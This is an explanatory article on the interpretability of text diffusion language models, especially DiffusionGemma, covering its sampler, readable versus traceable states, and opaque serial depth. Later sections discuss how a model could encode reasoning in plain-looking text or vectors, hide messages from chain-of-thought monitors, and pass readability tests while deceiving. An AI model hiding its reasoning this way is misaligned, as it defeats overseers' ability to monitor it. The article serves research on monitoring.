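# Interpretability of Iterative Refinement Generative Models Such as Diffusion Models

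## How refinement differs from left-to-right generation

Diffusion models produce a whole image or passage of text in rough form, then revise it over a series of steps. They first became popular for making pictures. In 2025 and 2026, several companies released diffusion models that write text, mainly because revising many words at once can be much faster than writing them one at a time. Interpretability is the study of how such systems arrive at their outputs. For diffusion models, it consists of two questions: whether a person can understand the model's state partway through, and whether a person can use a series of these states to reconstruct how the model got from the prompt to the output.

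The fullest evidence concerns DiffusionGemma, an experimental text model that Google DeepMind released with open weights on 10 June 2026. The announcement, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), compares an ordinary language model to a typewriter and the new model to a printing press that stamps a whole block of text. The comparison explains the model's speed but leaves out that it makes about a dozen passes over the same block, revising the text between passes.

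### Tokens, scores and uncertainty

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. DiffusionGemma's vocabulary has 262,144 tokens, according to *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026). The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training and stored in a table called the embedding matrix. The network then updates the list at each position layer by layer, partly through attention, which lets the computation at one position draw on other positions. At the end it outputs one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token at a given position.

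Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Before this step, the sampler (the procedure that picks tokens) divides the logits by a number called the temperature. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature to 0.4 keeps the ranking the same but raises the top token's probability, giving 0.92, 0.075 and 0.006.

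Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. For probabilities *p*, it is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the vocabulary, measured in nats. It is zero when one token has all the probability, about 0.1 nats when the probability is split 98 to 2 between two tokens, and about 12.5 nats when all 262,144 tokens are equally likely. In the toy example, entropy falls from 0.83 to 0.30 nats as the temperature drops.

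### What the order of writing rules out

A left-to-right model, which the literature calls autoregressive, treats the probability of a text as a chain:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

At each step, a left-to-right model computes probabilities for the next token given the text so far, and the sampler picks one token and appends it without changing the earlier ones. Attention in such a model is causal, meaning each position draws only on itself and earlier positions.

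*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) explains that in left-to-right generation, each token depends on the tokens before it and cannot affect them. If a model writes out a calculation and then an answer, the written calculation may have shaped the answer, but the written answer cannot have shaped the calculation. A reader can therefore rule out one of the two possible directions of influence between any two tokens without running an experiment.

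Left-to-right order rules out any influence of later text on earlier text, but it does not show which earlier text influenced the answer. The network can work out a result internally and write plausible steps before stating it, so the answer may not depend on the written calculation at all. Ruling out influence from later text is still a strong constraint to get from the text alone, and a model that revises its whole output does not provide it.

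### Generation as the removal of noise

To train a diffusion model, engineers damage real data by a known random amount and train a network to recover the original. To generate new data, the sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. Each pass, called a denoising step, leaves the output somewhat cleaner. The type of noise depends on the data, and three types are common.

For images, the corruption is Gaussian noise, a random amount drawn from a bell curve and added to each pixel value. The network usually predicts the noise, and the sampler subtracts some of that prediction at each step. This works because a pixel can be made slightly less red. Text has no obvious counterpart, and Grootendorst asks in *A Visual Guide to DiffusionGemma* how anyone would make the token "The" a little less "The". Some early text systems added Gaussian noise to the embeddings instead.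 According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), real tokens occupy a vanishingly small part of the embedding space, so generation tends to drift into regions that correspond to no token, and rounding to the nearest one then produces incoherent text.

Masked diffusion works with whole tokens. Training replaces some of them with a special mask token, and the network learns to fill them in. Generation starts with every position masked, and at each step the sampler fills the positions where the network's confidence passes a threshold. LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion family both work this way, according to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026). In the basic method, a filled position stays filled. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* treats this as a defect because the model cannot repair an early mistake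 when the surrounding text changes. However, it helps anyone trying to read the state. *One Block Ahead* (2026), a study of faster sampling, observes that the mask shows how far a block has progressed and that the revealed tokens are the only state to pass on.

Random-token diffusion, also called uniform-state or multinomial diffusion, corrupts a text by replacing tokens with others drawn at random from the vocabulary, rather than with a blank marker. DiffusionGemma uses this method. In its fine-tuning, each training example had a noise level *t* between 0 and 1, and every token in a 256-token block had probability *t* of being replaced. The training loss was the sum over all positions of −log of the probability the network gave the original token. The network therefore has to work out both which tokens are noise and what should replace them, but it can change any token in the block at any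 later step.

This flexibility makes such a block harder to read. A random token is an ordinary vocabulary entry and may even fit by accident, so the text alone no longer shows which positions are still unfilled, as it would with blanks.

DiffusionGemma uses random tokens rather than masks, according to both the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* and Google. When a position loses its token, the sampler replaces it with a new random one. Asaria and colleagues mistakenly call DiffusionGemma a masked model and describe these positions as returning to a masked state. The error doesn't affect their measurements, because they recorded when the sampler accepts each position, regardless of what the position held before.

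### DiffusionGemma's loop

The network first processes the prompt in a single pass with causal attention and stores intermediate results (the key-value cache) for later computations to use. The cache does not change while the model generates a block of output.

The sampler then fills a canvas, a block of 256 positions, with random tokens. The network runs over the whole canvas with two-way attention, so each position attends to every other position and to the cached prompt. It outputs logits for all 256 positions at once, about 67 million numbers.

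Next the sampler divides the logits by a temperature, which falls linearly from 0.8 at the first step towards 0.4 at the last of the 48 permitted steps. Most runs stop well before the temperature gets near 0.4. They take about 12 steps on average, and at step 12 the temperature is still about 0.71.

The probabilities now serve two purposes. One is to make a message for the next step, which Engels and colleagues write as

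S = softmax(logits / temperature) × W

where W is the embedding matrix. The result is a "soft embedding" for each position, an average of all token embeddings weighted by probability. If a position stands at 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", its soft embedding is seven tenths of the "cat" list plus three tenths of the "dog" list. At the next step a small extra network transforms these averages, and the model adds the result to the embeddings of whatever tokens are on the canvas. These are the self-conditioning vectors. At the first step there are no earlier predictions, so they are zero. (The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* counts the small network as the end of one step and Engels and colleagues count it as the start of the next, but the computation is the same.) A person cannot read such a vector directly, and how readable it turns out to be may depend on how the developers trained the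 model.

The other purpose is to choose tokens. The sampler draws a candidate for each position independently, so the candidates may not fit together. If two neighbouring positions could equally well hold "New York" or "Los Angeles", independent draws will produce "New Angeles" a quarter of the time. The sampler therefore keeps only some of its candidates. It ranks the positions from lowest entropy to highest and accepts the longest run from the top of the list for which the sum of the entropies, minus the largest of them, is no more than 0.1 nats.

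The rule subtracts the largest entropy to limit how much dependence between positions the independent draws ignore. That dependence equals the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy of the group. Since the joint entropy is at least as large as the largest separate entropy, the dependence cannot exceed the sum minus the largest entropy, which the rule keeps at or below 0.1.

Five positions with entropies 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.30 show how it works:

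| Positions in the run | Sum of entropies | Largest entropy | Sum minus largest | Within 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | yes |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | yes |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.08 | yes |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.14 | no |

The sampler accepts the first four positions and rejects the fifth. A limit on the plain sum would have stopped at three.

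Under this rule, acceptance does not always indicate confidence. The sampler always accepts the lowest-entropy position, however uncertain it is, because its entropy minus itself is zero. If the only entropies on the canvas had been 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30, the sampler would have accepted all three positions, since the total of 0.33 minus 0.30 leaves 0.03. Grootendorst's description of accepted tokens as individually confident holds for most of them, but the last one accepted can be quite uncertain.

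The sampler replaces the candidate at every rejected position with a new random token. According to Grootendorst, it does this because the network was trained on canvases in which wrong tokens were random, and a rejected guess left in place could mislead the next step.

The soft embeddings still preserve the guess, because they cover all 256 positions, including the rejected ones. A position can therefore hold a nonsense token on the canvas while its self-conditioning vector carries a leading candidate and two runners-up. In *DiffusionGemma Explained*, an annotated reimplementation of the model, Gao points out that the network can use this mismatch to tell noise from text. In Gao's code, each step passes only the probabilities to the next, and the tokens are drawn at random from them. Gao therefore suggests treating self-conditioning as the main input and the tokens as a source of randomness.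 On this view, someone who reads only the canvas between steps misses the more important part of the state. The tokens and vectors together form the bottleneck, the complete set of information that one step passes to the next.

Then the loop repeats. The sampler selects which tokens to accept again at every step, so it can accept a token at step 4 and reject it at step 9.

The loop ends early when the average entropy over the canvas is at most 0.005 nats and the most likely token at every position is the same as in the previous step. The model then outputs those tokens. The number of steps varies with the task. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives an average of 9.1 steps on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and 17.1 on competitive programming problems (Codeforces), both with the model's reasoning mode on.

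### Order between canvases and within them

Longer answers need more than one canvas. vLLM's *DiffusionGemma* (2026), a post from the developers of a widely used program for running language models, describes how the model moves from one canvas to the next. Once a block stops changing, the network processes it one final time with causal attention, adds the results to the cache and emits the 256 tokens. The finished block is then frozen, like the prompt, and the next block starts from a fresh random canvas. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of its turn.

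DiffusionGemma thus generates text left to right, one canvas at a time. According to *One Block Ahead*, it is the only diffusion language model known to combine this block-by-block scheme with random-token noise. Later canvases cannot influence earlier ones, so nothing in the fifth canvas can have affected the fourth. This guarantee is very useful for long outputs. On seven benchmarks, with reasoning switched on, the model's answers averaged 4,001 tokens, or about sixteen canvases. The guarantee does not apply within a canvas, so it does not help with answers short enough to fit in one.

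Within a canvas, the order of the words is not evidence of which came first. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives an example in which the prompt asks for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4, a left-to-right model, wrote −1, worked through the arithmetic, arrived at −25 and had to append a correction, so its text shows the mistake, the working and the correction in the order they occurred. DiffusionGemma's final output showed only −25 followed by the working, but its leading guess for the answer had started at −1, then changed to −15 and then to −25, all within five steps.

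The finished text shows none of this and reads as if the model had the answer before it started. The DiffusionGemma team thinks that the working, as it emerged, corrected the answer. This is plausible, and a left-to-right model could not do it. But it is one example chosen to make a point, and a sequence of changing guesses does not establish what changed them. The model is also free to fill a canvas in any order, but it may not always use that freedom. Asaria and colleagues measured a partial lean towards left-to-right order in most kinds of text.

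### A left-to-right twin

Gemma 4 is a natural comparison in that example because Google DeepMind built DiffusionGemma from it. DeepMind started with the trained weights of Gemma 4 26B A4B and fine-tuned them in two stages. The model has 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for any one token. The first stage trained it to denoise 256-token blocks with two-way attention. The second combined reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, with training to reach them in fewer steps. The two stages used less than a tenth as many tokens as the original model's training.

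These two models share a backbone and most of their training, which is rare. A difference in transparency between them therefore has fewer possible explanations than one between models built by different groups, which differ in many other ways. Engels and colleagues use Gemma 4 as the baseline throughout.

The match is imperfect all the same. DiffusionGemma is the weaker model, and its answers are shorter. The same weights can also write left to right, which helps to separate the effect of the extra training from the effect of generating by diffusion. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives these results with reasoning switched on:

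| | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 4,001 | 5,184 | 7,207 |
| Output speed, in tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

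(Gemma 4's speed includes a drafting technique that the middle column does without. Without it Gemma 4 also runs at 204.)

DiffusionGemma scores 19 points below Gemma 4 on the competition mathematics, but only 4 points below when it writes left to right. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the generation method, and a smaller part from the changed weights. Even when writing left to right, DiffusionGemma uses about 2,000 fewer tokens than Gemma 4, so much of its brevity comes from the fine-tuning. This matters when comparing how much a reader can learn from each model's written reasoning, because DiffusionGemma writes less of it.

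## A readable state and a traceable route are different things

Engels and colleagues say a model has variable transparency if people can understand snapshots of its state during its computation, and algorithmic transparency if people can use those snapshots to reconstruct how it arrived at its output. A model can have variable transparency without algorithmic transparency, but the reverse is hard to imagine under these definitions, because people would have to reconstruct the computation from snapshots they couldn't understand.

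### From 8 to 7

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of a text diffusion model whose first unfinished output is "The answer is 8" and whose next is "The answer is 7". Both are plain English, and a reader can fairly conclude that the model changed its best guess, but neither output explains why.

In DiffusionGemma, the 7 could have several explanations. The network may have used working elsewhere on the canvas to reach it. It may have ignored that working and recomputed the answer from the prompt. Or 8 and 7 may have been almost equally likely from the start, and the fresh random tokens at the rejected positions made 7 slightly more likely. Finding out would require an experiment, such as rerunning the step with the working scrambled in both the canvas tokens and the self-conditioning vectors, then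 checking whether 7 still appears.

A denoising run has many more possible influences to check than left-to-right generation. In a left-to-right passage of 256 tokens, each token can influence only later ones, which makes 32,640 possible links. In a single denoising step, each of the 256 new predictions can draw on all 256 positions of the previous state, which makes 65,536. A typical run of 12 steps has 11 such transitions and about 720,000 possible links. Most of these links probably have little effect, but the snapshots don't show which ones matter.

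The same gap exists in ordinary arithmetic. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, use the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number is a sum of products of the earlier ones:

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

so 42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that adds one number at a time to the list needs the earlier numbers to get 42, but few people would call the list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of how it got there.

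A different rule produces the same list by multiplying each Cₙ, starting with C₀, by (4n + 2)/(n + 2) to get the next number. For C₄ = 14, the multiplier is 18/6, or 3, which again gives 42. Here 42 depends only on 14 and its position in the list, whereas under the sum rule it depends on all five earlier numbers. The two programs leave identical snapshots, so nobody can tell them apart by reading the snapshots.

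### Why reading usually works for left-to-right text

A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, is usually more informative than a list of Catalan numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that it often lays out the reasoning explicitly, because language models learn from text in which people set out their reasoning. The reader gets the intermediate results and the words that connect them, in the order the model wrote them.

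Another advantage of left-to-right models is that anyone who has the text so far has all the information that the next pass of the network will receive. Levy and colleagues explain that the tokens are the only information that persists from one pass to the next, because the network could recompute everything in the key-value cache from them.

These advantages are weaker or absent within a DiffusionGemma canvas. Each snapshot may resemble human writing, because the model learned to predict human writing, but nothing in that writing resembles the change from one snapshot to the next. People publish finished arguments, and no large body of text shows someone revising 256 words at once, a dozen times over. The training data therefore gives much less reason to expect the revisions to follow a human line of reasoning than to expect the snapshots to be readable.

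Even in left-to-right models, a readable chain of thought may not explain the answer. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add only one word each time. This person would write whatever helps with the next step, which might be private abbreviations or only the result of several sums done in their head. An onlooker could read every word and still misunderstand the method. Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning tokens are a state that lets the computation continue, not an explanation of it.

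To support this, Levy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the reasoning text left out factors that had affected the answer, and others in which models did not use details from the reasoning they had just written. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch in a controlled test of whether the human meaning of such text affects performance. Levy and colleagues cite it among studies in which models learned to write irrelevant reasoning and still answered accurately.

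These results show that readers cannot rely on a chain of thought as an explanation. Levy and colleagues sometimes write as if it usually fails as one, but the results do not show that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments that point the other way, in which models that needed written reasoning to do a task well struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. Levy and colleagues also suggest that training on so much human language may bias models toward using words in their ordinary senses, because a private code would take extra computation. If so, variable and algorithmic transparency tend to go together in left-to-right text because of how developers train these models, and different training could produce one without the other.

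### Two criteria for a readable state

A readable state has no precise technical definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat coherent-looking text as only a sanity check and propose two stronger criteria.

One is a question test, which checks whether someone can answer questions about the computation using only the state. Testers set up a task in which they already know some fact, such as whether the prompt contained a hint, and check whether a reader can recover it. The reader is usually another language model because human readers are slow.

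A wrong answer on this test may mean that the reader misunderstood the state or that the state doesn't contain the fact. For example, "The answer is 7" doesn't explain the change from 8, so a person can understand the sentence without being able to explain the change. Ideally, testers would ask only about the state itself, but it is hard to independently establish what is true of a single state, so they ask about the whole computation instead. Their scores therefore reflect a mixture of variable and algorithmic transparency. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which testers search for questions that a reader gets wrong even though the state must contain the answer.

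The other criterion concerns training. A state is likely to be readable if developers trained it directly to imitate human text, or to look good to human judges, and if other goals put little pressure on it. The reasoning is that a model predicts human text best when it uses words the way people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this to six kinds of state, roughly from most to least readable:

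| State | What shaped it in training | Expected readability |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought of a model with instruction tuning only | Human text and human ratings | Readable |
| Intermediate outputs of a text diffusion model | Predicting clean text in a single step | Readable |
| Chain of thought of a reasoning model | Human text, then rewards for completing tasks | Probably readable, but much more reinforcement learning could change this |
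| Chain of thought made of probability mixtures of tokens | The same training as ordinary tokens | Readable, but possibly harder to use |
| Continuous vectors in place of a written chain of thought | Varies | Uncertain |
| Ordinary activations inside the network | No direct training towards language | Not naturally readable |

### DiffusionGemma's training

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published this ranking in March 2026, three months before the release of DiffusionGemma. They ranked text diffusion models near the top, assuming that training applies one denoising step and then compares the result with human text. They explain in a footnote that if training ran several steps before the comparison, it would also make the earlier outputs useful to the later steps, whether or not a person could read them.

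DiffusionGemma's first training stage, in which it learned to denoise corrupted text, largely fits the assumption. The self-conditioning vectors complicate this slightly because they have to come from an earlier pass. In the fine-tuning recipe that Google DeepMind released with the model, half the examples use vectors from a previous pass and the rest use zeros. As long as the error signal from the second pass doesn't reach the first, the first pass is still trained only to predict clean text.

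The second stage does not fit. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the model generated complete denoising runs with many steps, and training used these runs for reinforcement learning and for sampler distillation, which reduces the number of steps. The average score on two hard benchmarks, one in science and one in programming, rose by 10 points, and the number of tokens generated per pass rose from 5 to nearly 20. Training on complete runs rewards early steps that set up later ones, whether or not a person could follow them.

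This pressure may grow in future models. The DiffusionGemma team found that the second stage kept making the model faster even after the reward had stopped rising. Developers who want a faster model therefore have a reason to extend the part of training that does the least to keep the states readable.

On the training criterion, DiffusionGemma's canvas tokens are closer to the chain of thought of a reasoning model than to the diffusion models that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had in mind. The self-conditioning vectors are closest to the probability mixtures in the fourth row, except that DiffusionGemma's training did adapt the model to use them. The second stage may help readers because it made the model's predictions less uncertain, so each vector should sit closer to the embedding of a single token. But a vector close to the embedding of "cat" is informative only if the network uses that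 token with its ordinary meaning.

Engels and colleagues note that the model builds its vectors from token embeddings, which pulls the vectors towards real words. They cannot tell whether the transparency they found comes from the architecture or from this particular training, and they warn that a large amount of reinforcement learning on outcomes could make future models much more opaque. The training history makes it plausible that the states are mostly readable, but confirming this requires direct tests of the vectors.

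### Codes that look like plain text

Levy and colleagues describe a program that computes Catalan numbers but writes each one with 10 added: 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. At each step it subtracts 10 from every number in the list, computes the next Catalan number and adds 10 to the result. At the end it subtracts 10 from the last entry and reports 42. Every state is a list of ordinary numbers, but a reader who takes them at face value will misread all of them.

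The question test can expose this code if testers ask which value the program has found for C₃, because the reader will answer 15 when the correct value is 5. The reader will still pass if testers ask only whether the numbers are getting larger.

The training criterion can only indicate whether training allowed a code, not whether the model uses one. Imitating human text would give a model little reason to add 10 to every number, but a reward for the correct final answer would not discourage it, because the plain list and the coded list both lead to 42.

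Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a further check, which Roger used in a 2025 study of reasoning models. Testers replace the state with a paraphrase that means the same to a person and see whether the model's performance drops. If it does, the model may have been using something other than the ordinary meaning. Performance can also drop simply because the wording is unfamiliar, so Roger first fine-tuned the models lightly on both the original and the paraphrased text.

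Paraphrasing would break a code that depends on word choice, such as writing "large" for yes and "big" for no. But it could easily miss the Catalan code, because if a tester changes "15" to "fifteen", a program that understands both forms will still subtract 10 and get 5. Testers therefore need paraphrases to find codes in the wording and questions with known answers to find shifted meanings. The paraphrase test would also be awkward to run on DiffusionGemma, because testers would have to replace the vectors as well as the tokens, and a paraphrase of a different length would move everything after it on the canvas.

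All of these tests might miss some codes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that transformers, the type of network used in both Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, can support hidden messages that no practical test can detect. They expect that someone who deliberately fine-tuned a model to hide its reasoning would eventually succeed. Passing the tests is therefore weaker evidence if someone has trained the model to deceive its readers. Engels and colleagues concede that their argument for treating DiffusionGemma's states as readable is "not airtight". They think the risk of mistaking deceptive reasoning for harmless reasoning is higher when translated vectors are labelled "interpretable" than when written text is.

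### A mistaken claim in the technical report

Even specialists can confuse the two kinds of transparency. In August 2026, two months after Engels and colleagues published their audit, the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* remarked that the self-conditioning vectors map robustly to readable tokens, "preserving the model's algorithmic transparency". It cited Engels and colleagues and Asaria and colleagues for this claim.

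Mapping vectors to tokens is evidence of variable transparency. However, Engels and colleagues judge algorithmic transparency to be lower in DiffusionGemma than in left-to-right models, because every prediction on the canvas can change at every step, which lets the model spread a complicated procedure across many positions. They worked out parts of the procedure in a handful of cases, but they describe these as initial evidence.

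The study by Asaria and colleagues does not support the remark either. They describe their measure of acceptance order as a rank correlation and "not a mechanism", so they avoid causal language. They did not test the self-conditioning vectors.

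## How much computation happens between readable steps

Readable snapshots are more useful when little computation happens between them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed measuring this with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations a model can carry out without passing through a readable state. They wanted to make precise a common argument for monitoring a chain of thought. The argument is that left-to-right models must write out their reasoning on hard tasks because a single pass through the network allows only a limited number of operations in a row. A model that could do the same reasoning in unreadable vectors would not have to write it out.

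### Counting operations in a row

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure a network's computation by circuit depth, a concept from the theory of computation. They treat the network as a circuit in which wires carry numbers and gates perform simple operations. A gate can combine two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function such as a square root to one number. The depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Counting layers would be simpler, but it isn't clear what a layer is, and an attention layer does more than a plain linear one.

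Operations that can run at the same time add only one step to a computation's depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. A sum of *n* numbers has depth log₂ *n*, rounded up. Some calculations seem to allow no such shortcut. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Rule 110, a row of on-or-off cells that updates repeatedly. Each cell's new state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. As far as anyone knows, finding a cell's state after many updates requires working through them in order, however many processors are available.

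Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The hidden units use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up four products | Apply ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |

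The total depth is 9. Widening both hidden layers from 4 units to 1,024 would raise it only to 25, because each of the two sums would then have a depth of 10 instead of 2. Adding layers increases depth much faster than widening them.

Many different circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of a network is that of the shallowest one:

depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits of polynomial size that compute f, of the longest path in the circuit

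"Polynomial size" means the number of gates is at most some fixed power of the number of parameters in the network. Without this limit, a shallow circuit could compute almost any function by using a table of the correct output for every possible input.

Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as a large network. Any circuit that computes this function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's own program is one such circuit once each large sum is split into additions of two numbers. All published figures are therefore upper bounds, and the true minimum depths could be much lower.

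### Where the count restarts

To calculate opaque serial depth, someone first marks certain points in the circuit as readable. The depth count restarts at each of these points, and the opaque serial depth is the longest stretch between two of them.

In a left-to-right model, every token is readable, so the longest stretch of computation between readable steps is one pass through the network. Each layer sums across its *D* activations and, in attention, across the *N* tokens of context. With *L* layers, the depth is proportional to L(log N + log D). For Gemma 3 1B, a small left-to-right model from Google, the depth is 4,370 + 8 log₂ N, so doubling the context adds only 8. At the model's maximum context of about 32,000 tokens, the depth is 4,490.

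Some experimental models reason in continuous "thoughts" instead of written tokens, feeding the network's final vector back in as the next input. If nobody can read these vectors, a chain of *M* thoughts puts *M* passes between readable steps. Recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from token to token, fall in between, with a depth proportional to (L + N) log D.

For text diffusion, the amount of computation between readable steps depends on what information passes from one denoising step to the next. Engels and colleagues derived the formulas in the last two rows below, where *C* is the number of positions on the canvas and *T* is the number of denoising steps.

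| Model | Readable points | Opaque serial depth is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right transformer | Every token | L(log N + log D) |
| Chain of *M* continuous thoughts | Prompt and answer | M · L(log N + log D) |
| Text diffusion, readable states | Every denoising step | L(log N + log D + log C) |
| Text diffusion, unreadable states | Prompt and finished canvas | T · L(log N + log D + log C) |

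The factor *T* appears because opaque depth depends on the longest path, and each step can build on unreadable results from the step before, so that path runs through the network *T* times. The factor remains even when the canvas tokens are readable, because in DiffusionGemma the longest path can bypass them through the self-conditioning vectors.

The count of unreadable steps restarts at the end of each canvas, because only the finished tokens carry over to the next one. DiffusionGemma therefore has at most 48 unreadable steps in a row, however long its answer is. A chain of continuous thoughts has no such limit, and 1,000 of them would make the computation 1,000 times as deep as a single pass.

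### The figures for DiffusionGemma

Engels and colleagues calculated depths for DiffusionGemma and its left-to-right counterpart, Gemma 4 26B A4B, at a context of 256,000 tokens. Gemma 4's depth was 21,235. DiffusionGemma's was 23,571 (1.1 times Gemma 4's) if the states between steps are readable and 608,016 (28.6 times) if they are not.

The higher figure assumes all 48 permitted steps. Engels and colleagues note that DiffusionGemma normally stops after 12 to 16, which would cut the depth to about a third. Their two figures differ by 584,445, which is exactly 47 times 12,435, so each step after the first appears to add 12,435. The two middle rows below use this increment to estimate the depth more closely.

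| Steps in a row without a readable state | Opaque serial depth | Ratio to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 160,356 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 210,096 | 9.9 |
| 48 | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The ratio also varies by task, because the model takes more steps on harder tasks. With the average step counts given earlier, the ratio would be about 5.9 for grade-school mathematics (9.1 steps) and 10.5 for competitive programming (17.1 steps).

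These increases are large by the standards of left-to-right models. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) estimates that the depth of such models grows by about 22% a year if training compute keeps growing at its historical rate. At that pace, they would take 10 or 11 years to match the increase from one pass of Gemma 4 to a typical DiffusionGemma run with unreadable states.

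### How exact the counts are

Engels and colleagues used an automatic calculator that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released. The calculator breaks a model's program into basic operations and adds up the depth along the longest path. This takes a few seconds, whereas a careful count by hand can take several hours.

The calculator overestimates depth because it misses shortcuts. Suppose a unit multiplies six inputs by weights, then sums the products and adds a constant. The calculator counts adding the constant as a separate step and gets a depth of 5. A person would include the constant in the main sum and get 4. On four Gemma 3 models, the calculator's results were 27% to 29% higher than the hand counts (5,728 instead of 4,490 for the smallest). Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this error acceptable given the time saved. The error also largely cancels out when comparing two models by the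 ratio of their depths, if both are overestimated by a similar percentage.

That may not happen with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks (the experts) and sends each token to a few of them. For efficiency, the code sorts the tokens by expert and later restores their order. Engels and colleagues explain that this reordering doesn't affect the real depth, but the calculator counts it anyway. The effect could be large, since the calculator gives only 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B, a bigger model without experts.

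Sorting 256,000 prompt tokens takes a deeper circuit than sorting 256 canvas tokens, so the calculator probably inflates Gemma 4's figure more than it inflates the later denoising steps. This would explain why the calculated depth of 48 unreadable steps is only 26 times that of one step, when the formula implies a factor closer to 48. If so, the true ratio for unreadable states is higher than 28.6, and the ratios for 12 and 16 steps are also too low. Nobody has published hand counts for these two models that would confirm or rule this out.

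Hand counts also depend on what a single gate can do. Sheffield and colleagues let a gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. One gate can then multiply two activations by fixed weights, add the results and apply ReLU, which takes three gates in a row under the original rules. With this and similar savings, they count a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B instead of 4,490. Absolute figures are therefore hard to interpret. For models with secret architectures, Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers report depth as a multiple of a public model's, counted in the same way.

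A long path can also consist of trivial work. Sheffield and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a left-to-right model, was unusually deep for its type, largely because each of its 61 layers runs two repetitive rescaling procedures. Each procedure has a depth of about 100, and together they add 12,200 to the model's depth. But each handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could not contain any meaningful hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and suggest that weighting each path by the amount of computation along it might be better.

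### Whether the model uses its depth

Opaque serial depth is an upper bound on how much serial reasoning a model could do without readable intermediate steps, but it does not show that the model does any. Denoising steps might contribute very little, for instance if most of them only make minor changes to a result that the first few reached.

Liu and colleagues prove that if a diffusion model can reliably solve a problem with infinitely many steps, and its network's depth stays fixed as the problem grows, then some circuit of fixed depth can solve it too. Theorists usually model a single pass of a transformer as a network of this kind. The proof relies on an earlier result that the sampler's error shrinks in proportion to *d*/*T*, where *d* measures how many independent ways the output can vary and *T* is the number of steps. If *d* is fixed, a fixed number of steps gets close enough to the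 ideal output however large the problem is, and running a fixed-depth network a fixed number of times still gives a fixed depth.

They also cite experiments in which extra steps stopped helping. Image quality levelled off at around 300 steps, and a text model predicted text about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

The theorem doesn't settle how much serial computation DiffusionGemma does between readable steps. Liu and colleagues exclude networks trained for a different objective, and DiffusionGemma's second training stage rewarded complete runs for good answers. They also exclude cases in which *d* grows with the problem, as it might when a model has a whole canvas for its working rather than a single answer to fill in. The theorem only limits what happens as problems grow without end, so the "fixed" extra depth could still be a factor of 48, enough for a lot of hidden serial work on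 problems of ordinary size.

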